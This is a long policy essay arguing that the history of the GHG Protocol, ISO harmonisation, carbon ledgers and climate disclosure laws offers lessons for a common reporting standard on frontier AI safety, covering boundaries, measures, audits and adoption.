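# How a common reporting standard for AI safety could form, with carbon accounting as the precedent

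## What a reporting standard is and what carbon reporting has to do with AI

A reporting standard is a set of rules for what a company's report must contain and how the company works out each item, so that readers can compare different companies' reports. Listed companies have drawn up their financial accounts under such rules for most of a century. In 2001, two non-governmental organisations, the World Resources Institute (WRI) and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), published similar rules for greenhouse gases, a voluntary standard called the GHG Protocol. According to GHG Protocol's *About Us* page, 97% of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed emissions to CDP, a non-profit that collects such reports, used the standard in 2023.

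The companies that build the most capable AI models have no common reporting standard. They publish reports on the dangers of their models and the precautions they take, but each chooses its own format and tests, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a difference between two reports reflects a real difference between the companies. Carbon reporting began in much the same way, so it is reasonable to consult its history, including its failures, before writing rules for AI.

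### One plant, two owners

Suppose companies A and B each own half of a power plant that A runs, and the plant emits 100,000 tonnes of CO2e in a year (carbon dioxide equivalent, the unit that puts different greenhouse gases on one scale). If the companies count by ownership share, each reports 50,000 tonnes. If they count by control, A reports all 100,000 and B reports none. Both methods are defensible, but if the two companies pick different ones, their reports won't add up to the plant's emissions.

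| A counts by | B counts by | A reports (tonnes) | B reports (tonnes) | Sum (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| share | share | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| control | control | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| control | share | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| share | control | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

In the bottom row half of the plant's emissions have disappeared, and neither company has lied.

A standard can settle such choices in advance, but the GHG Protocol, the most widely used carbon standard in the world, only partly settles this one. Green (2010), in *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, explains that companies may draw their boundaries by equity share or by control, so the standard allows every row of the table. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?* attributes overlapping boundaries between companies to this discretion.

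A disclosure framework is looser than a reporting standard. It gives guidance on which topics to report but doesn't fix how to measure them. A and B would each describe how they handle emissions from joint ventures in their own words and use their own methods of calculation. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a draft framework from a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. It lists AI topics that a company might cover under governance, strategy, risk management and metrics, and states that it is not intended to create a new standard.

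A mandate is a law or regulation that requires companies to report, whether or not it names a standard. For example, EU law requires large power producers to report their emissions. The GHG Protocol does not itself require any company to report. It uses "shall" for the steps a company must take to claim that it follows the standard and "should" for advice, but Green notes that nobody monitors compliance or punishes breaches.

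The GHG Protocol also supplied the terms most people now associate with carbon reporting. It sorts a company's inventory, the full count of its emissions for a year, into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 all other indirect emissions in its value chain. The emissions from A's power plant fall under A's Scope 1. A bakery that buys the electricity counts the same emissions under Scope 2, and a supermarket that sells the bread counts them under Scope 3. The scopes are designed to overlap between companies, so adding up every company's total counts many tonnes several times.

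### Comparable, auditable, material

Reports are comparable when their differences reflect the companies and not the reporting methods. The top two rows of the table pass that test and the bottom two fail it. Comparability is not one of the GHG Protocol's five main principles. Deloitte's *1.2 Accounting and Reporting Principles* quotes them: relevance, completeness, consistency, transparency and accuracy. Consistency there means that one company uses the same methods from year to year. The form on which the University of Mannheim (2023) proposed changes to the GHG Protocol lists comparability, but only among additional principles for land use and carbon removals, with the words "if relevant". An AI reporting standard meant to let readers rank developers would have to require more than the GHG Protocol does.

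A report is auditable when an outsider can test its statements against evidence and stated criteria. An outsider can't test "We take our climate duties seriously", but can test a statement that a plant burned 42,000 tonnes of coal if it is backed by delivery notes and a published conversion factor. On this point too, carbon reporting is weaker than its reputation suggests. According to a critique in ProMarket, companies may report industry-average emissions as their own, which leaves them little reason to collect figures that an auditor could check.

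A claim should be informative as well as checkable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI company whose only claim is that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm this, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

The claim lacks materiality. Information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could change a reader's decision, so materiality depends on who the reader is. Partnership on AI distinguishes two kinds. Financial materiality concerns investors and lenders, who want to know about the company's prospects. Impact materiality concerns readers such as governments, academics and civil society groups, who want to know how the company affects everyone else.

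The intended readers of an AI safety report could determine much of its content. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The researchers considered this consistent with an older finding that companies free to choose what they report will cover risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed, so the percentages describe an unusual subset of developers. The pattern still suggests that an AI safety standard written only for investors could miss risks that matter to the public.

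### Frontier developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own cutoff for which models count. Brundage and colleagues count models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

These companies publish three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a policy, written in advance, on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo that compares these policies with international risk management standards, identifies capability thresholds and evaluation triggers as typical contents. If a model proves capable of something specified as dangerous, the developer must take certain precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies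 that have published a safety framework, starting in September 2023. Despite the similar name, a safety framework differs from a disclosure framework because it deals mainly with how one company will conduct itself. Some safety frameworks include reporting rules, such as channels for reporting incidents, but each company writes them only for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that lawmakers have begun to write these policies into reporting requirements.

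A model report, which companies often call a system card, describes a model's capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. In a risk report, the developer uses that evidence to argue how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, whether or not the public ever gets access. Anthropic already issues risk reports periodically under its safety framework.

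### Why look to carbon

Companies measured their emissions before any law specified how. In 1997 the oil company BP set up an internal emissions trading scheme and found that it had no uniform way to count its emissions. It wrote a protocol within months, and by the end of the year it had inventories for 1990 and for 1994 to 1996. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, using methods they developed for their own needs.

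Carbon reporting and AI reporting both deal with technical content, and in both cases the companies hold the evidence. No official can work out a refinery's emissions without its fuel records. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts its case for AI reporting from the same fact, that the organisations that develop and deploy frontier systems have the best access to information about them.

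People also cite competing schemes as a similarity between carbon reporting and AI, but the competition was mostly in sustainability reporting as a whole. The accountancy bodies AICPA & CIMA describe that field as fragmented, with inconsistent terms and some organisations combining several standards and frameworks at once. SASB, itself one of the competing schemes, names four that a single international board later consolidated. The standard for counting a company's emissions never had much competition. When Green looked in 2010, the only alternative at company level was a little-used tool from the UN Environment Programme. AI already has plenty of overlapping guidance, so it may be more like sustainability reporting as a whole than emissions accounting.

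Carbon accounting was modelled on financial accounting. One of its creators said the corporate standard was meant to be a "GHG GAAP", after the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) that US companies follow in their financial reports. The revised edition, GHG Protocol's *A corporate reporting and accounting standard revised edition*, promises "a true and fair account" of emissions, which echoes the language of British auditing. O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*, describes how GAAP developed. After the crash of 1929, a private body, the American Institute of Accountants, proposed the term and standardised practices that businesses already used. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies to report truthfully, regularly and in a standard format, but left the details to the accountants. Since 1973 a non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written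 the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises and oversees its work.

Some people in AI policy admire that arrangement. NTIA, a US government agency, called it "an obvious referent for AI assurance" in *Financial Assurance* (2024), and Brundage and colleagues treat system cards as the counterpart of financial statements. O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project set out to find "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". After a year, it acknowledged that it had made little progress at first because it was hard to agree on a common language for such a new technology.

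Others have also connected climate or sustainability reporting to AI. Witzel and Bhargava (2023), in *AI-Related Risk*, made an early case for overseeing AI through the environmental, social and governance reports that companies already produce. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* draws on the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) and attributes its strength to the sponsorship of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. By contrast, Partnership on AI argues in *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* that companies need no new standard, only guidance on applying the existing ones to AI. That may be right for reports to investors, but it does little for a reader who wants to know whether two developers tested for the same dangerous capability in the same way.

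Saeri and colleagues give the fullest version of the comparison. They see climate reporting as having moved from inconsistent voluntary disclosure to systematic measurement, then to a common framework, and finally to a mandate, and they place AI at the first stage. But the framework, the TCFD's recommendations, came in 2017, after both a detailed standard and a mandate for some companies. The GHG Protocol appeared in 2001, and the EU's emissions trading scheme, which depended on compulsory reporting, began in 2005. Anyone planning a route for AI should probably not count on the stages arriving in sequence.

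### Where the two cases differ

AI risk has no common unit of measurement like the tonne in carbon reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a proposed governance regime, objected that loss of control and even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests counting compute, the processing power used to train a model, because cloud providers already meter and bill it, but grants that "Compute is not harm". Even compute needs accounting rules, since, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out, nobody has settled which activities to count. A standard can still be introduced before its hardest part is finished. In 2010, nine years after the GHG Protocol came out, Green still described the methods for most of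 Scope 3 as nascent.

Thousands of companies report their carbon emissions, but there are perhaps only a dozen frontier AI developers. Having so few companies should make agreement easier, but it also means that one or two refusals could defeat a voluntary standard. Auditors would also depend on a few large clients, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as examples of how such dependence can distort an auditor's judgement.

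Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. A full account of how testers got past a model's filter on questions about pathogens could help someone build a weapon, which a refinery's fuel records could not, but a sceptical reader would need that account to judge the filter. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many such details confidential, but say these reasons fall far short of explaining all the gaps in current reports. They would let independent auditors read the unredacted text and confirm that the redactions are justified.

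Models also change within months, and the software around them changes faster. A carbon inventory describes a past year and stays true of that year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit finding about an AI system can mislead within days or weeks, because the developer has since adjusted the model or users have found new uses for it. An annual report, which is standard in financial and carbon accounting, could be out of date before anyone reads it.

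Whoever drafts a standard for frontier AI has to settle four things in order. The first is the boundary, which determines which companies and models the report covers, and whether it includes models that a developer uses only internally. A and B's dispute over the power plant was about the boundary, so more careful measurement would not have resolved it. The second is the measures, meaning what developers report about each model and how they work it out. The third is the audit, which needs auditors with enough access to test the claims and enough independence to publish a bad result. The last is how to get developers to use the same standard, whether through an industry body, legislation, or pressure from investors, insurers and customers.

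## How NGOs and companies made one voluntary carbon standard

When BP began counting its emissions in 1997, governments had methods for counting the emissions of whole countries and rough ones for single projects, but almost nothing for companies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had issued guidelines for national inventories in the mid-1990s. For offset projects such as tree planting, Green cites a 1997 working paper that listed seven protocols and guidelines, most of them rudimentary. The UN's format was little more than a two-page questionnaire. BP needed company figures for its internal trading scheme, which it planned to use to cut its emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. Its competitors generally had no reliable inventories either.

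### From a pledge to a published standard

In October 1998 BP, General Motors, Monsanto and WRI published *Safe Climate, Sound Business*, which called on companies to measure their emissions and report them openly. The four also promised to develop a joint protocol for doing so, though Monsanto did not help draft it.

WRI discovered that WBCSD, whose members are large companies, had a similar plan. Janet Ranganathan, who led the work at WRI, went to London and met WBCSD's David Moorcroft in a pub, and WRI traces the partnership to that conversation. The date of the agreement is uncertain, since Green places it after the 1998 pledge and GHG Protocol's official history puts it in late 1997. Ranganathan told Green that two separate efforts would have amounted to a "distandard". WRI had the technical expertise, and WBCSD had access to the companies that would have to use the standard. Moorcroft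 remembered industry and environmental groups as hostile to each other at the time, so either side could easily have dismissed a protocol that the other wrote alone.

The partners set up a steering group that included WWF, Shell, Norsk Hydro and Tokyo Electric. Its members served as individuals, so they did not have to negotiate for their employers, and most early participants already wanted to lead on climate. The drafters also let users leave out non-essential parts they disliked, which gave people less reason to walk out and start a competing standard but made the reports harder to compare. The three scopes were another compromise, because the group could not easily agree on how far a company's responsibility extended. It defined Scope 3 but left it voluntary.

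In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became a major funder and participant, and promised to use the standard in Climate Leaders, its own voluntary programme. That reassured companies that the US government would take the rules seriously. One EPA official told Green that working with WRI also "gave them cover" to pursue a policy out of line with the Bush administration's views.

Companies tried out the first draft, and KPMG and other accounting firms checked whether the method gave consistent and replicable results. The first edition, published in September 2001, listed over 300 contributors from some 200 organisations. Many of them later promoted it.

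In 1999 the cement maker Holcim surveyed its own holdings and found seven methods of measuring emissions that gave widely different figures for the same activities. It brought its work to WRI and WBCSD, which released a version of their standard for cement in 2002, and eleven producers tried it out. Holcim then promoted it across the industry, though some Asian firms that already measured differently resisted. By 2009 a Holcim executive estimated that the tool covered nearly all cement production in the US and EU and about 65% worldwide, excluding China.

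### The rivals

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had released its own corporate method, the GHG Indicator, a year earlier, in 2000. The Indicator, conceived in 1997, was a simple internal tool for small and medium-sized companies. One of its creators told Green that UNEP never publicised it widely, did little to update it, and did not intend it to compete with the GHG Protocol. Green doubts the last claim, because a simpler tool for a different audience should have been able to survive alongside the larger one. The UN's name and a head start were not enough to sustain the Indicator. UNEP had done little to find users, while WRI and WBCSD had recruited theirs throughout the GHG Protocol's drafting.

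The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies, was a more serious rival. It proposed its own method after the GHG Protocol came out. Ranganathan and her colleague Pankaj Bhatia attributed this to oil and gas companies that opposed climate action and had not shaped the existing standard, while Moorcroft attributed it to ISO's "mind set". WRI and WBCSD joined the ISO talks, and companies that had helped draft the GHG Protocol argued there against a second standard. After about five years of negotiation, ISO published ISO 14064-1 in 2006. Green describes it as almost identical to the GHG Protocol, the main difference being that ISO required third-party verification. Each side agreed to promote the other's standard. ISO's meeting documents are not public, so this account comes mostly from people on the GHG Protocol's side, which prevailed.

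### Green's explanation

Green treats the GHG Protocol as a case of private actors making rules that no state had asked for. She explains both why companies and programmes wanted the rules (demand) and why no government or international body provided them (supply).

Using the standard saved organisations money and effort. It came with software, a how-to guide and technical support, so a company did not have to invent a method. The director of Climate Leaders realised how much work a new method would take and decided that "it just made sense" to use this one. As more organisations adopted the standard, the risk of having to switch to another one later also fell.

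Companies could also prepare early for regulation they expected. A company that joined the drafting could influence rules that might later become binding, which Moorcroft thought was much easier than undoing a regulator's finished proposal. A company that only used the standard could set up its measurement systems before regulation arrived. It could also establish a credible baseline, so that a later law might credit it for emissions cuts it had already made. California's registry was a response to chief executives who wanted that protection.

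The last benefit was a better reputation. Shell, for example, had suffered bad publicity over its operations in Nigeria and the Brent Spar oil installation, and wanted people to see it as helping to solve social problems.

The main obstacle to governments supplying a standard was their disagreement over emissions trading. Trading emissions requires measuring them, so governments that disagreed about trading had little reason to develop measurement rules together. The EU wanted countries to make their cuts at home, while the US, Japan, Canada, Australia and others wanted as much trading as possible. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol created trading mechanisms without settling how countries would use them, and the deadlock lasted until the EU softened its position in 2001.

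The UN climate secretariat was the obvious body to write a corporate standard, but it had neither a mandate nor enough staff. In 2001 it reported 58 professional staff for all its work. The GHG Protocol had a project team of 22 and hundreds of contributors. Green adds the precondition that private expertise must already exist, which it did here, though only in a few companies, NGOs and agencies.

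### Causes and luck

The GHG Protocol's recruitment of users is a more likely explanation for its success than the gap governments left, because UNEP worked in the same gap without similar recruitment and its indicator failed. Recruitment also helps explain why ISO adopted the Protocol's text despite having far greater reach. The cement industry followed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The expectation of regulation was probably a cause too, and could be one even if no regulation followed. The US withdrew from the Kyoto process while companies there were still preparing for federal rules. Cynthia Cummis, who worked on the standard at the EPA and later at WRI, remembers little pressure from politicians or investors in the late 1990s. Companies seem to have acted on the rules they expected and on what their competitors were doing.

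The timing was mostly luck. The drafting ran from 1998 to 2001, almost exactly the years of the deadlock over trading. If the EU and the US had agreed at Kyoto, the secretariat might have received a mandate and a budget. WRI and WBCSD were also lucky to learn of each other's plans before either had published anything, though they chose to merge them.

This is one case, and most of Green's interviewees had helped to make or spread the standard. Companies that considered it and rejected it are largely missing from the evidence. Green also leaves open whether NGOs alone, or companies alone, would have written the same rules. Someone drafting an AI standard can copy the joint sponsorship, the road tests and a government programme's early promise to use the result, but can't arrange for governments not to intervene for three years. Some lawmakers have already begun to write AI reporting rules.

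### How the standard spread

Most early adopters were registries, voluntary programmes that collect companies' emissions reports. Green counted about 25 major reporting programmes that used the GHG Protocol by 2010. Some had copied from one another. The Climate Registry, which covered most of North America, drew on four sources, each either the GHG Protocol itself or derived from it.

WRI also helped set up programmes in Mexico, Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. In GHG Protocol's *Looking Back on the Past Twelve Years*, Bhatia recalls that Brazilian officials at first saw no need for company-level figures. In China the word "protocol" caused alarm because its translation implied mandatory action.

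Of the seven emissions trading schemes operating when Green wrote, only the voluntary Chicago Climate Exchange used the GHG Protocol. Most of the others measured emissions at individual plants, where each tonne has one clear source. Company accounts overlap, which is tolerable in a voluntary report, but in a market it could let two companies claim the same tonne. The GHG Protocol therefore did best where reporting was voluntary, though later laws borrowed from it.

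CDP, then called the Carbon Disclosure Project, gave companies a reason to report their emissions and an audience for the reports. According to Wikipedia's *Carbon accounting*, it began in the UK in 2002. It sends companies questionnaires on behalf of institutional investors, who want to know which of their holdings new climate rules might hurt. In 2008, 1,550 companies supplied emissions data. CDP strongly recommended the GHG Protocol but did not require any particular method.

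Most adoption figures are based on CDP's respondents. These figures include the share Russell gave in *Looking Back on 15 Years of Greenhouse Gas Accounting*, written around the start of 2014.

| Date | Share using the GHG Protocol | Companies counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | over 50% | those reporting to CDP | Green |
| 2010 | over 85% | 2,487 in a CDP survey, including indirect use through other programmes | GHG Protocol |
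| c. 2013 | 81% | Global 500 | WRI |
| c. 2014 | at least 85% | those reporting to CDP | Russell |
| 2023 | 97% | S&P 500 companies that disclosed to CDP | GHG Protocol |

The rows count different groups, so they don't show a clean trend, and all but the first come from the standard's own makers. Measured use depends heavily on which group is counted. In 2009, over half of CDP's respondents used the standard, but only 18% of the US Fortune 100 appeared on the GHG Protocol's list of corporate users. Still, no source shows a competing corporate standard that was nearly as widely used.

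### The merger with ISO and the current revisions

Although ISO 14064-1 was nearly a copy of the GHG Protocol, the two organisations kept developing their standards separately for almost twenty years. In September 2025 they announced a partnership to harmonise their existing standards and write new ones together. On 29 July 2026 the organisation that maintains the GHG Protocol, which now goes by the same name, announced that the two would publish a single corporate standard under both names (GHG Protocol, 2026). It will replace the 2004 edition of the GHG Protocol, the separate documents on Scopes 2 and 3, and ISO 14064-1. GHG Protocol promised a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028. It had also appointed its first chief executive, Tim Mohin, in April 2026 (ESG Dive, 2026).

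The hardest part of the revision so far is Scope 2. A company can currently report its electricity emissions based on the power it has contracted to buy, so a bakery that runs its ovens at four in the morning can buy certificates from a distant solar farm and report clean electricity. Terrascope (2026), a company that sells carbon accounting software, identifies two disputed reforms. Hourly matching would require the solar farm to generate power in the same hours the bakery uses it, and deliverability would require that the farm's electricity could plausibly reach the bakery.

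A consultation on Scope 2 drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Respondents disagreed about both the purpose of the figure and how to calculate it. GHG Protocol is now considering whether to offer several reporting approaches. That might keep everyone's support, as flexibility did in 2001, but two bakeries with identical ovens and contracts could then report different numbers.

A related proposal would split a company's report into separate statements for physical emissions, emissions adjusted for certificates and contracts, and the estimated effect of the company's actions on emissions elsewhere. Companies could not subtract one from another, so readers could see how much of a claimed reduction came from certificates and contracts. The stakes are high enough that senior executives become guarded or go quiet when Worland raises the subject, as he reports in *Carbon Accounting May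 Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About* (2026).

### The challenge from carbon ledgers

The main challenge to the GHG Protocol comes from accounting scholars Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna. In *Accounting for Climate Change* (Kaplan and Ramanna, 2021), they call Scope 3 the "fatal flaw" of emissions reporting, because hardly any company can trace emissions reliably through many tiers of suppliers and customers. In ProMarket the same year, they claimed that most companies either ignore the rules on indirect emissions or fabricate the numbers.

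Their alternative, E-liability, treats emissions like a cost that travels with a product. As Kaplan (2024) sets it out, each company starts with the emissions that its direct suppliers have recorded in the goods it buys. It adds its own direct emissions, divides the total among its products and passes the figures to its customers. Nobody has to estimate anything more than one step away. Suppose a mine, a steel mill, a door maker and a car factory each sell everything they make to the next company in the chain:

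| Company | Own emissions (tonnes) | Passed on with its product (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | 10 | 10 |
| Steel mill | 90 | 100 |
| Door maker | 5 | 105 |
| Car factory | 15 | 120 |

The chain emits 120 tonnes, and the car buyers end up with 120 tonnes on the ledger. Under the GHG Protocol, companies that reported all their own and upstream emissions would keep the right-hand figures, which add up to 335 tonnes, in their inventories.

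The idea gained powerful backers on 20 October 2025, when the Carbon Measures coalition launched to develop a ledger system. Trellis counted 19 founding companies, including ExxonMobil, BASF and the steelmaker Nucor. Two weeks later the coalition and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) launched an expert panel, co-chaired by Ramanna, to write the rules. ICC's *Technical Expert Panel on Carbon Accounting* argues that company-level reports rely on averages and estimates, so a steelmaker that invests in cleaner production looks much like one that doesn't. It says ledgers would give accurate figures for each product, which would let buyers choose the cleaner steel and let governments limit emissions per tonne.

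Critics object mainly to what the ledger leaves out. WRI's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* explains that the ledger follows a product only until the product leaves the producer, while the GHG Protocol also covers use and disposal. NewClimate Institute's *Why scope 3 emissions accounting matters* argues that this omits most of an oil company's emissions, which come from customers burning what it sells. Scope 3 also distinguishes a carmaker that sells petrol cars from one that sells electric cars. Zuckerman (2026), in *Time Lauds Head of ExxonMobil Anti-Climate Initiative as a "Climate Leader"*, makes the same complaint about Toyota, a coalition member, which would no longer be accountable for its cars' exhaust.

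Defenders of the GHG Protocol see double counting as one of the standard's greatest strengths because it gives several companies a reason to cut the same tonne of emissions, according to Business Chief's *BlackRock & ExxonMobil*. Systemiq's *Strengthening Carbon Accounting to Accelerate Decarbonisation*, a joint statement from January 2026, warned that parallel systems would raise costs and make reports less comparable.

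ICC and Carbon Measures both say the ledger is designed to complement the GHG Protocol and ISO standards. NewClimate Institute is sceptical because ExxonMobil has publicly called the use of the GHG Protocol to manage company emissions "flawed and counterproductive". The expert panel is broader than the coalition. It includes people from Shell, Dow and BASF, as well as a former chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the head of the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy think tank.

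The two systems serve different purposes, so they could in principle coexist. A ledger would suit a buyer comparing two tonnes of steel, provided that every supplier back to the mine took part. Scope 3 is better for judging how far a company's business depends on emissions, even if the figure is rough. The two would conflict if lawmakers accepted a ledger in place of Scope 3, because oil companies and carmakers could then report far smaller totals without changing what they sell. A similar dispute is likely in AI over whether a developer's report should cover harm that customers do with its models.

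The ledger remains largely untested. *Carbon Measures Coalition Signals Growing Momentum for Ledger-Based Carbon Accounting* (Inside Energy & Environment, 2025) described E-liability as still at the prototype stage. NewClimate Institute lists BMW, Tata Steel and others as claiming to have piloted it, but found no complete public method to check those claims against. On 12 November 2026, Carbon Measures (2026) announced a Singapore office and its first single-country pilot. At its launch, the coalition planned to finish its framework within two years, about a year before the joint GHG Protocol and ISO standard is due.

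## How carbon reporting became law and where the law was cut back

Environment agencies wrote their own carbon reporting rules, first for industrial plants and then for listed companies, although lawmakers could have made the GHG Protocol compulsory as it stood. Central bankers and investors who worried about how climate change might affect asset prices later brought carbon reporting into financial regulation. This spread the GHG Protocol into the rules of many more countries, but governments and courts have since cut back several of the resulting mandates.

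### Rules for plants and rules for companies

In a December 2007 spending act, the US Congress told the EPA to write a rule requiring greenhouse gas reporting. The EPA issued the rule in October 2009, and the first reports covered 2010. Plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2e a year must generally report, as must suppliers of fossil fuels and some industrial gases. About 8,000 plants and suppliers file reports.

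This programme draws little on the GHG Protocol. It counts emissions plant by plant, which avoids the problem of companies A and B and their shared power station, and it prescribes methods for each type of source, including how often some operators must test their fuel. Its figures are therefore easier to compare than those in most company inventories. But they don't add up to a company's footprint, because they leave out small sites, foreign plants and purchased electricity.

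The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 gave ministers until April 2012 either to require companies to report their emissions or to explain to Parliament why they had not. The CBI, the main employers' lobby, supported a mandate, and Nick Clegg, then deputy prime minister, announced one at the UN's Rio summit in June 2012. Since the autumn of 2013, companies listed on major exchanges have had to state their yearly emissions in the directors' report. The regulations cover roughly what the GHG Protocol calls Scopes 1 and 2. Companies can choose their own method as long as they name it, though official guidance recommended the GHG Protocol among others. In 2019 the government extended the duty to large unlisted companies and exempted those that use little energy.

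### The route through finance

In September 2015 Mark Carney, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned insurers that the worst costs of climate change would fall beyond the period for which markets and politicians plan. The G20's finance ministers had already asked the Board to look into the matter. In December the Board set up the TCFD under Michael Bloomberg, with members from banks, insurers, pension funds, large companies and accounting firms.

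The TCFD's June 2017 recommendations contain eleven disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. In one, a company describes how its strategy would hold up if the world cut emissions quickly. For calculating emissions, they refer companies to the GHG Protocol. Investors then pressed companies to use the recommendations. In January 2020 Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, asked the companies it invests in to report in line with the TCFD's recommendations and SASB's standards.

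Companies now faced requests from several overlapping schemes. In September 2020 five of the organisations behind these schemes, including CDP and SASB, said they would work towards a common system. The same month the International Federation of Accountants called for a sustainability board alongside the one that writes international accounting rules, and IOSCO, the association of securities regulators, backed the idea. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees those accounting rules, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) at the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021.

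The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 sets general requirements for reporting sustainability risks that could affect a company's finances, and IFRS S2 covers climate. IFRS S2 keeps the TCFD's four headings but turns guidance into requirements, including disclosure of emissions in all three scopes. The Financial Stability Board disbanded the TCFD that October because the task force had finished its work.

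The ISSB can't require anyone to report. IOSCO endorsed its standards in July 2023 and asked IOSCO members to consider adopting them. By June 2025 the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or used the standards or were moving to do so. They include Australia, Brazil and Japan, though national versions differ.

The EU wrote its own, more ambitious rules. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of December 2022 would have covered about 50,000 companies. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting, drafted the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) that those companies must follow. The ISSB writes its standards for investors, while the ESRS cover both how sustainability issues affect a company's finances (financial materiality) and how the company affects people and the environment (impact materiality).

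### Three ways into law

A private standard becomes law most directly when a law cites it. California's SB 253, a 2023 law on company emissions, requires reports that conform to the GHG Protocol. IFRS S2 also requires companies to measure emissions under the GHG Protocol, unless a regulator or stock exchange demands another method. Lawmakers who cite a private standard get a tested method immediately, but they also take on its weaknesses and depend on a private body to maintain it. IFRS S2 names the 2004 edition, which the joint standard with ISO is due to replace in 2028. Unless the ISSB amends its text by then, companies in many countries will have to follow an edition that its makers have withdrawn. California's law lets the regulator consider a different standard starting in 2033.

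Lawmakers can also copy a standard's concepts without adopting its text. In its 2024 climate rule, the SEC used Scopes 1 and 2 but wrote its own definitions and did not require the GHG Protocol's methods. This lets the regulator keep control, but companies may have to prepare two slightly different sets of figures.

A regulator can also accept a report that a company made for another purpose. SB 261, California's companion law on climate risk, lets companies submit reports prepared under the TCFD's recommendations or IFRS S2. The state went further in SB 253's first year, when companies that already had emissions data could submit an existing annual report or one made for a voluntary initiative, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). This saves companies work but makes their reports harder to compare.

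### What lawmakers softened

Mandates usually require less than their first drafts did, and require it later. For example, the SEC's 2022 proposal required many larger companies to report Scope 3 emissions, but the final rule dropped that requirement. The table compares the final rule with SB 253 as enacted, Australia's version of the ISSB standards, and the CSRD as the EU amended it in 2026.

| | SEC rule (2024) | California SB 253 | Australia | EU CSRD (amended) |
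|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | emissions from larger listed companies only | revenue above $1 billion | three groups, largest first | over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover |
| Phasing | nearly two years before most disclosures | Scopes 1 and 2 in 2026 | groups start between January 2025 and July 2027 | two-year delay for companies not yet reporting |
| Scope 3 | none | from 2027 | from a company's second year | required where material |
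| Liability | shelter from private suits for some statements | no penalty for good-faith Scope 3 errors | only the regulator can sue over some statements for three years | left to member states |
| Assurance | up to ten years before the stricter level | stricter level from 2030 | stricter level from 2030 | stricter level dropped |

Most of these concessions delay or narrow the duty to report without changing how a company calculates a figure, so they need not make the remaining reports less comparable. The exception is the SEC's materiality test, which required even large companies to report emissions only if the figures were material and would have let each company judge that for itself. An investor who found no figure could not have told whether the company's emissions were small or its managers had set a high threshold for materiality.

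### The federal rules in the United States

The SEC approved its climate rule by three votes to two on 6 March 2024, according to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Besides emissions, the rule covered climate risks, targets and the cost of severe weather. Business groups and Republican state attorneys general sued, arguing that the SEC had exceeded its powers, while environmental groups sued because they thought the rule too weak. On 4 April the SEC suspended the rule until the courts had decided.

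They never did. In March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule, and in July it asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to rule anyway. A judgment against the rule would have spared the agency having to repeal it through the usual procedure. The court declined in September and put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it.

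The SEC proposed repealing the entire rule on 29 May 2026 and took comments until 3 August. As of early December the repeal does not seem to be final, so the rule still formally exists, though it has never taken effect.

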